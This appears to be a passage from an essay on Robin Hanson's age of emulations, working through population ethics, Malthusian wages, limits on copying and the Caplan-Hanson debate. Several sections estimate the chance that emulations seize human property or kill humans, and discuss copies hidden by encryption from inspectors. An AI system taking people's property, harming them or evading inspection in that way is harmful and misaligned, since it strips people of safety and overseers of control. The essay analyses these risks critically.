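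It would be much crueller if it began after the million workers existed. Each would suddenly be 25 short, and about 360,000 would have to stop running before wages recovered. A tax on landowners could raise the same 16 million without removing any workers, and it would leave the owners with 84 million instead of 80 million. The humans who had gained most would then pay for those who had lost their wages.

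### Would the humans keep their wealth?

The few humans would be rich and would no longer work. Caplan argues on Econlib that emulations would probably take the humans' property, and perhaps their lives, within about a year.

Emulations would live through millennia in one calendar year. Suppose a year contains a hundred generations, and each has only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating the humans. The chance that none does is 0.995^100, or about 61 per cent, so the humans have about a 39 per cent chance of losing everything within the year. Caplan also thinks the risk would grow, because after a few generations the emulations would have their own identity and few friends among the humans.

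Hanson's book offers a "reasonable hope" that emulations would not kill humans and take their wealth. We don't do this to retirees, partly because it would threaten the legal and financial systems everyone relies on, and partly because many of us know and love some retirees. If humans and emulations used the same courts, banks and governments, retired emulations would have reason to fear any attack on human property. In 1994 Hanson gave similar reasons why short people don't kill all the tall ones. They might belong to the next group of victims, and some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he advised against banishing emulations to space or the seas, taxing them especially heavily, or treating them as property.

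This is a good reason to expect a low risk in any one generation, but Caplan had already assumed a low risk. When Hanson replied that he had offered a hope, not a guarantee, Caplan asked on Econlib whether the arithmetic was wrong and, if so, why.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on how long a generation lasts. A hundred generations of 25 years would take 2,500 years, while Hanson's typical emulation experiences about a thousand years in each calendar year. If a generation means a working career, it might last two centuries.

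| Risk per generation | 5 generations (200 years each) | 40 generations (25 years each) | 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 4% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 18% | 39% |
| 2% | 10% | 55% | 87% |

Caplan's calculation also assumes that each generation faces the same risk, independently of the others. But the generations might share institutions that are either sound or fragile. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the institutions are fragile, in which case each generation faces a 5 per cent risk of expropriation, and that there is no risk if they are sound. The first generation's risk is still 0.5 per cent, but the risk over a hundred generations is only about 10 per cent.

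On the other hand, 0.5 per cent may be too low. With 25-year generations, it means one expropriation every 5,000 years on average, and few classes of landowners have kept their property for nearly that long. The workers would also have a strong motive, since the owners' income in the example equals the whole wage bill. Seizing it would double every worker's income at first. If they also shared it equally with new copies, copying would bring them back to 100 each, as it did with the grant of 50, but that prospect may not deter them.

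Caplan doesn't expect a revolt, because he thinks employers would copy only docile people. He writes on Econlib that he hopes the age of emulations comes, though he thinks it extremely unlikely. The danger he describes applies to workers with ordinary human characters, as Hanson expects most of them to have.

A large enough risk of being destroyed by the emulations would cancel out the benefits to humans of being rich. Suppose their welfare is 80 if they keep their property, zero if the emulations destroy them, and 60 if nobody makes any emulations. Making emulations leaves them worse off on average once the risk passes 25 per cent. On the total view, the humans' deaths would matter little, because the emulations supply nearly all the welfare in world E. Even if the emulations killed every human, total welfare would still be more than thirty times that of humanity alone.

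## Would a smaller, richer population be better, and could it last?

On the total view, ten trillion poor emulations can easily outweigh ten billion rich humans. But the same hardware and energy could support fewer emulations living much better, which might produce more total welfare.

### The best size for a fixed supply

Suppose *N* people share a fixed supply of resources *R* equally, so each consumes *c* = *R*/*N*. Let *c*₀ be the consumption at which a life is neutral, and let each person's welfare be ln(*c*/*c*₀), where ln is the natural logarithm. Welfare is zero at *c*₀ and negative below it. Each doubling of consumption adds about 0.69 to welfare, so an extra dollar raises a rich person's welfare less than a poor person's. Total welfare is *N* × ln(*R*/(*N*·*c*₀)).

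An additional person adds their own welfare to the total but reduces everyone else's consumption by about 1/*N*. Each of those people's welfare falls by about 1/*N*, so together they lose about 1, however rich they are. Adding people therefore raises total welfare only while the newcomer's welfare is above 1, and the total peaks when everyone's welfare is 1. That happens when *c* is *e* times *c*₀, or about 2.72 times the neutral level.

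The table uses *R* = 1,000,000 and *c*₀ = 1.

| Consumption per person | People | Welfare per person | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 952,000 | 0.05 | 46,500 |
| 2.72 | 367,900 | 1 | 367,900 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 2.30 | 230,300 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 4.61 | 46,100 |

The 952,000 people just above neutral have only an eighth of the highest possible total welfare, barely more than the total for 10,000 people who are each about a hundred times richer. The Repugnant Conclusion still holds in principle, because Parfit was free to imagine more resources. But exceeding the total welfare of 100,000 people at 10 would take about 4.7 million people at 1.05, who would use nearly five times the resources.

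The result depends on the shape of the welfare curve. Atkinson (2012), in *Optimum population, welfare economics, and inequality*, points out that if welfare is the square root of consumption, total welfare keeps rising as people multiply and get poorer. On that curve no life is bad, however little the person has. He also shows that almost any population size can be the best one if the curve has the right shape, so the figure of 2.72 is only an illustration. But if lives become bad at some level of consumption above zero, adding people until everyone is at that level can't be best.

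Atkinson applies the logarithmic function to the real world, setting the neutral consumption level at the old global poverty line of $1.25 a day. The best consumption level is then $3.40 a day. Average consumption was more than seven times that, so on these assumptions the world's population was far below the best size.

With a critical level *k*, a newcomer's welfare has to exceed 1 + *k*, so the best consumption rises to *e*^(1 + *k*) times the neutral level. (Atkinson's formula for this has a small error.) A critical level of 1 raises the best consumption to 7.39 times neutral and cuts the best population in the table to about 135,000. A critical level of 2 would make Atkinson's best consumption about $25 a day.

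An emulation's income must at least cover the cost of the computer it runs on. Suppose everyone shares equally and copying continues until each share just covers that cost. If the computer costs 1.05 times the neutral amount, the result is the 952,000 people in the table. If it costs 0.9 times neutral, the result is 1.1 million people with bad lives and a total welfare of about −117,000. If it costs 5 times neutral, nobody can live on 2.72 times neutral, and every copy raises total welfare until there are 200,000 people with a welfare of 1.61 each. Whenever the computer costs more than 2.72 times neutral, the total view favours the largest population possible.

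That case is close to Hanson's scenario, in which a worker who can barely pay for its hardware still lives in comfort. The best population is then Malthusian, but its members have lives well above neutral.

### When the newcomers work

The calculation so far assumes that newcomers only consume, but emulations would be created to work. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that utilitarians should weigh the happiness of extra people against what everyone else loses. The economist James Meade took account of what the extra people produce. Under the resulting *Sidgwick-Meade rule*, which Atkinson sets out, an extra person reduces what others can consume only by what that person consumes minus what they add to output. The population is the right size when the newcomer's welfare equals the welfare the others lose by covering this difference. In symbols, *U*(*c*) = *U*′(*c*) × (*c* − *m*),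 where *U* is welfare, *c* is consumption per person, *U*′ is the welfare gained per extra unit of consumption, and *m* is what the newcomer adds to output.

In the economy described earlier, the wage is 100,000 divided by the square root of the number of workers, and landowners receive as much as all the workers together. If the workers shared all the output, each would consume twice what one more worker adds to it. A newcomer would then reduce the others' combined welfare by half a unit instead of one, and the best consumption level would fall from 2.72 to 1.65 times neutral.

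Suppose a life on 100 a year, the bare running cost, is exactly neutral. The next table counts only the workers' welfare.

| Copying | Income from land and machines | Workers | Income per worker | Workers' total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Owners keep it | 1 million | 100 | 0 |
| Limited | Owners keep it | 368,000 | 165 | 184,000 |
| Free | Workers share it | 4 million | 100 | 0 |
| Limited | Workers share it | 1.47 million | 165 | 736,000 |

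Free copying brings the workers' welfare to zero whether or not the owners share their income, because new copies absorb whatever the workers receive. Limiting copying helps even if the owners keep their income, but sharing it as well makes the workers' total welfare four times as large. Sharing also allows more workers than the free market would create. On these figures, a million workers get too little of what the land yields, but they aren't too many for the land.

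The answer still depends on the income at which a life would be neutral. If that is 50 a year, running costs are twice the neutral level, and the total view favours having all four million workers.

Atkinson observes that if machines did most of the work, extra people would add less to output, so the best population would be smaller. Inequality can also make the best population smaller. In the fixed-supply example, if half the people get three times as much as the other half, the best average consumption rises from 2.72 to 3.14.

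Giving priority to the worse off can have the opposite effect. Suppose everyone is equally well off, but we add up the square roots of their welfare, so that a person's first unit of welfare counts for more than their second. Spreading resources over more people then looks better, and the best consumption level in the fixed-supply example falls to 1.65. Dasgupta reports in *Birth and Death* that as aversion to risk and inequality grows, the best living standard falls towards the point where life is neutral. Atkinson quotes him as still finding it "puzzling" that equality should matter so much here.

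Maskin, in *Commentary on Partha Dasgupta's Birth and Death*, accepts Dasgupta's reply to Parfit that any life above zero is good if the zero point for well-being is set correctly. But he thinks Parfit may have a point if whoever chooses the population is like a parent. Parents want their children's lives to be very good, and might have no children if they could offer them only slightly good lives. An emulation could feel this way about her copies, though a lender probably wouldn't.

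### Can Malthusian stagnation be efficient?

In *Malthusian stagnation is efficient*, Córdoba and Liu (2022) consider what a benevolent planner would choose in an economy where land is fixed and parents love their children. If more land became available or technology improved in any of many ways, the planner would, in the long run, support more people and leave each person's consumption unchanged. A Malthusian economy could therefore result from a deliberate choice to have a larger population rather than a richer one.

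In the paper's model, the best level of consumption per person depends on the net cost of raising a child, which is what the child costs its parents minus what it will later earn. The higher this cost, the better it is to spend resources on giving each person a good life rather than on creating more people. In the simple market version that opens the paper, halving the price of the goods a child needs halves everyone's long-run consumption.

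This is a grim result for emulations, because copying an adult costs almost nothing beyond the hardware. Córdoba and Liu also find that when some kinds of people are cheaper to raise than others, the planner creates more of the cheaper kind and gives each of them less. Emulations would be much cheaper than biological humans, so such a planner might choose something like Hanson's world, with a few rich humans and a vast number of poor emulations.

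But calling an outcome *efficient* is weak praise, because it means only that no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Córdoba and Liu use one version that counts everyone who might ever live and another that counts only the people alive at the start. *Endogenous population growth* (2023) notes that both lead to stagnation, and warns that such standards can have unexpected consequences. Córdoba and Liu's opening model also gives every life positive welfare, however poor, which excludes by assumption the main worry about subsistence. The model's parents care how their children fare, whereas a lender who funds a copy is concerned with being repaid.

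Renström and Spataro, in *The Optimum Growth Rate for Population under Critical-Level Utilitarism*, study an economy that can accumulate capital. They find that, under standard assumptions, the total view favours the fastest possible population growth and the average view favours the slowest. A medium-sized population living comfortably is therefore easier to defend when resources are fixed than when more people can keep producing more.

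### Limiting the copies

Even if everyone agreed on the best population size, clans that decided separately how many copies to make would probably exceed it. Maskin notes that families deciding for themselves would have more children than a generation deciding together, because each family gives less weight to the crowding it causes for others. A clan has the same incentive and can add members in an afternoon.

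To defend limits on reproduction, Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would surely restrict this, if only to keep their welfare systems from going bankrupt. They might require parents to deposit enough money to support each child before making it, or issue a fixed number of permits. If we would accept such rules for ourselves, applying them to emulations needn't be unfair discrimination.

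A deposit puts more of the cost on whoever makes the copy. In *niknoble's shortform*, niknoble worries that if we create people faster than we find new resources, everyone's share shrinks. A reader answers that if creators have to provide for the people they create, only the creators' shares shrink. This protects other people's wealth but not their wages, since a rich clan that creates and endows a thousand surgeons still lowers the pay of every other surgeon. Deposits would therefore have to be large, or permits scarce, to keep workers well above subsistence.

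Any limit that raises wages would tempt people to run hidden copies. Hanson warned in 1994 that a ban in one country would only delay emulations until another country developed them. He added that even a world government might miss copies hidden by encryption.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) agree that society would have to inspect private computers. They suggest a digital inspector that could look at everything on a machine, report only whether a crime was taking place, and then forget the rest. Its code could be public, so that owners could check how it worked. Such an inspector would protect privacy better than a human search. But encryption might still hide some copies, and the inspector would itself be a mind that somebody had to trust.

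Hidden minds would still need chips, electricity and cooling, so a government could also watch hardware factories and power supplies. That way it wouldn't have to find every file, but it would need to control a whole industry.

It would also have to decide what to do with any illegal copy that inspectors found. Deleting the copy would punish it for its maker's crime, but letting it stay would reward the maker. Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting illegal copies' political power, which would at least stop people from making them to win votes.

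### Rights for clans

A reader in *Superintelligence 18* proposed giving rights to "citizen units" instead of individuals. A unit could be one person or a billion copies of that person. Every unit would have the same number of votes and the same basic income, and would manage its own affairs. A unit that doubled in size would halve its basic income per member, so other units would have less reason to fear its growth.

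Another reader noted that clans which choose to be crowded will contain most of the population unless they are very rare. Suppose there are a thousand clans and each receives 100,000 a year, enough to run at most a thousand members. If 990 clans keep ten members each, their 9,900 people have 10,000 a year apiece. If the other ten clans make as many copies as they can afford, their 10,000 people live on 100 a year each. More than half of all people are then poor, even though only 1% of clans are.

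The proposal also gives each clan great power over its members, because a clan that may delete its own copies can threaten them with deletion. Readers argued over how any law against abuse could work. One suggested an equivalent of child protection services, with foster clans for mistreated copies. Another asked when a copy becomes a separate person, with the right to leave and not be killed. Nobody would let parents delete a child, but many possible minds fall between a child and an exact duplicate, and any line drawn between them would be somewhat arbitrary.

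Clans that preferred a comfortable life would also have to defend their share against clans that spent everything on work, which might attack by hacking or lobbying as well as by force. The proposal's author assumed that some authority would prevent crimes between clans. A critic replied that almost any system is feasible if we assume an authority that can enforce any law it likes.

Hanson objected on moral grounds to limits of every kind. He told another reader that abundance for everyone requires strong limits on population, so it means abundance for people who already exist and "the worse poverty possible" for those who don't. But people who never exist don't experience poverty. On the total view, their absence is a loss if they would have had good lives, but if running costs are close to the neutral level, crowding would cause a larger loss.

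### Bostrom's single decision-maker

Bostrom argues that only a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could hold back reproduction permanently. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, a powerful machine, or even a moral code that everybody upheld. It could leave most of life alone as long as it could step in when some way of living threatened to crowd out the rest.

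He considers simpler remedies first. A society could try to prevent ruthless competitors from arising, but some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and there is no ethical way to remove them. A society could also rely on people to spend their own money preserving what they value. But competitors might steal the money, later generations might value other things, and each person might leave the expense to everyone else.

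Taxes and subsidies could favour minds that keep their leisure and friendships. But a country that adopted these policies would fall behind rivals without them. Suppose the economy doubles every 33 days in a country with the policies and every 30 days in one without. If the two economies start equal, the faster-growing one is about twice as large after a year and about 2,000 times as large after ten.

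Bostrom's argument is therefore strong in the long run but weaker over the year or two that Hanson expects the emulation era to last. After a year, the restrained country would still have nearly a third of the combined economy. Its workers would by then have lived well for about a thousand years of their own time, so a limit may be worth having even if it eventually fails.

The greater danger is that the authority succeeds and then governs badly. To last, a singleton must have no outside rivals and must prevent any internal challenge to its constitution, and those conditions would protect a tyrant just as well as a wise government.

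Suppose a good singleton would hold the population in the first table at the best level, giving a total welfare of 367,900, compared with 46,500 under free copying. If a bad singleton would leave the same number of people with a welfare of −1 each, gambling on a singleton raises expected total welfare only if the chance of a bad one is below about 44 per cent. At −5 each, the chance must be below about 15 per cent. Nobody knows how to estimate this probability, and a tyranny with access to people's minds could be far worse than −5.

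Bostrom's later book *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a world where technology can supply almost anything instantly, and asks what would give life purpose. Schwitzgebel replies in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) that such ease is unlikely to last. Two people can't both come first in a contest, and nobody can fully control others who also want full control. More importantly, once a single lineage begins to copy itself without limit, everyone has to compete with it for resources, even those who don't want to reproduce. He guesses that futures without such competition would be unstable.

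He doesn't think the competition has to be hostile. He thinks it might reward cooperation, loyalty or artistic taste, and that it would keep life from becoming pointless. That is some consolation, but a poor reason to prefer a Malthusian world, because many people whose livelihoods are secure find purpose in raising children, making music or climbing mountains.

### Compared with no emulations at all

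A world with limited copying can also be better than one without emulations. World S, described earlier, has ten billion humans at 60, and world E has ten billion humans at 80 and ten trillion emulations at 2. In a hypothetical world L, E's resources instead support 100 billion emulations at 60 alongside the same humans.

| World | Total welfare | Average welfare | Value with a critical level of 5 |
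|---|---|---|---|
| S (no emulations) | 600 billion | 60 | 550 billion |
| L (fewer, richer emulations) | 6,800 billion | 61.8 | 6,250 billion |
| E (many poor emulations) | 20,800 billion | 2.08 | −29,250 billion |

L is better than S on all three views. E is better than L only on the total view, and only if its emulations have welfare above 0.6.

Hanson has compared only the extremes. On Econlib (2016), Caplan asked him to rate three things from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise): the Earth as it is, the age of emulations, and that age if humanity dies out within a year. Hanson took 0 as the worst possible future and 10 as the best. He gave 2 to a future in which humans never develop emulations or any other AI and eventually die out naturally. He gave 5 to reaching the age of emulations, because he thought civilisation would then have a decent chance of continuing. If biological humans died out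 a year later, his rating fell only to 4.9.

Caplan wrote on Econlib that this was what he had "expected and feared". He isn't at all worried that robots will wipe out humanity, but he thinks it would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that "an infinite population of ems would not mitigate" it. He thinks Hanson would be horrified to see robots kill everyone he knew, and finds it mysterious that Hanson feels no need to reconcile that horror with his optimism about the distant future.

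Hanson replied that a fall from 5 to 4.9 is a huge harm if the value of the whole future is huge. He added that Caplan's view makes sense only to people who think a mind must be made of particular kinds of atoms, which he called a "bizarrely numerological moral theory". In *My Questions For Bryan*, he again asked readers to judge the book by its forecasts, not by how good or bad they think the scenario is.

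Hanson is right that a tenth of a point can represent an enormous loss, but his reply about atoms misses part of Caplan's objection. Someone can believe that emulations are conscious and still think that the deaths of billions of people who want to live would be a catastrophe that creating other people wouldn't make up for.

His ratings are also weak support for a Malthusian population. Now that AI exists, the future he rated 2 is no longer available. He said he gave emulations three extra points because civilisation would be more likely to survive, and he never mentioned how many workers there would be or how well they would live. A smaller, richer population of emulations might make civilisation just as likely to survive, but Caplan didn't ask him to rate one.
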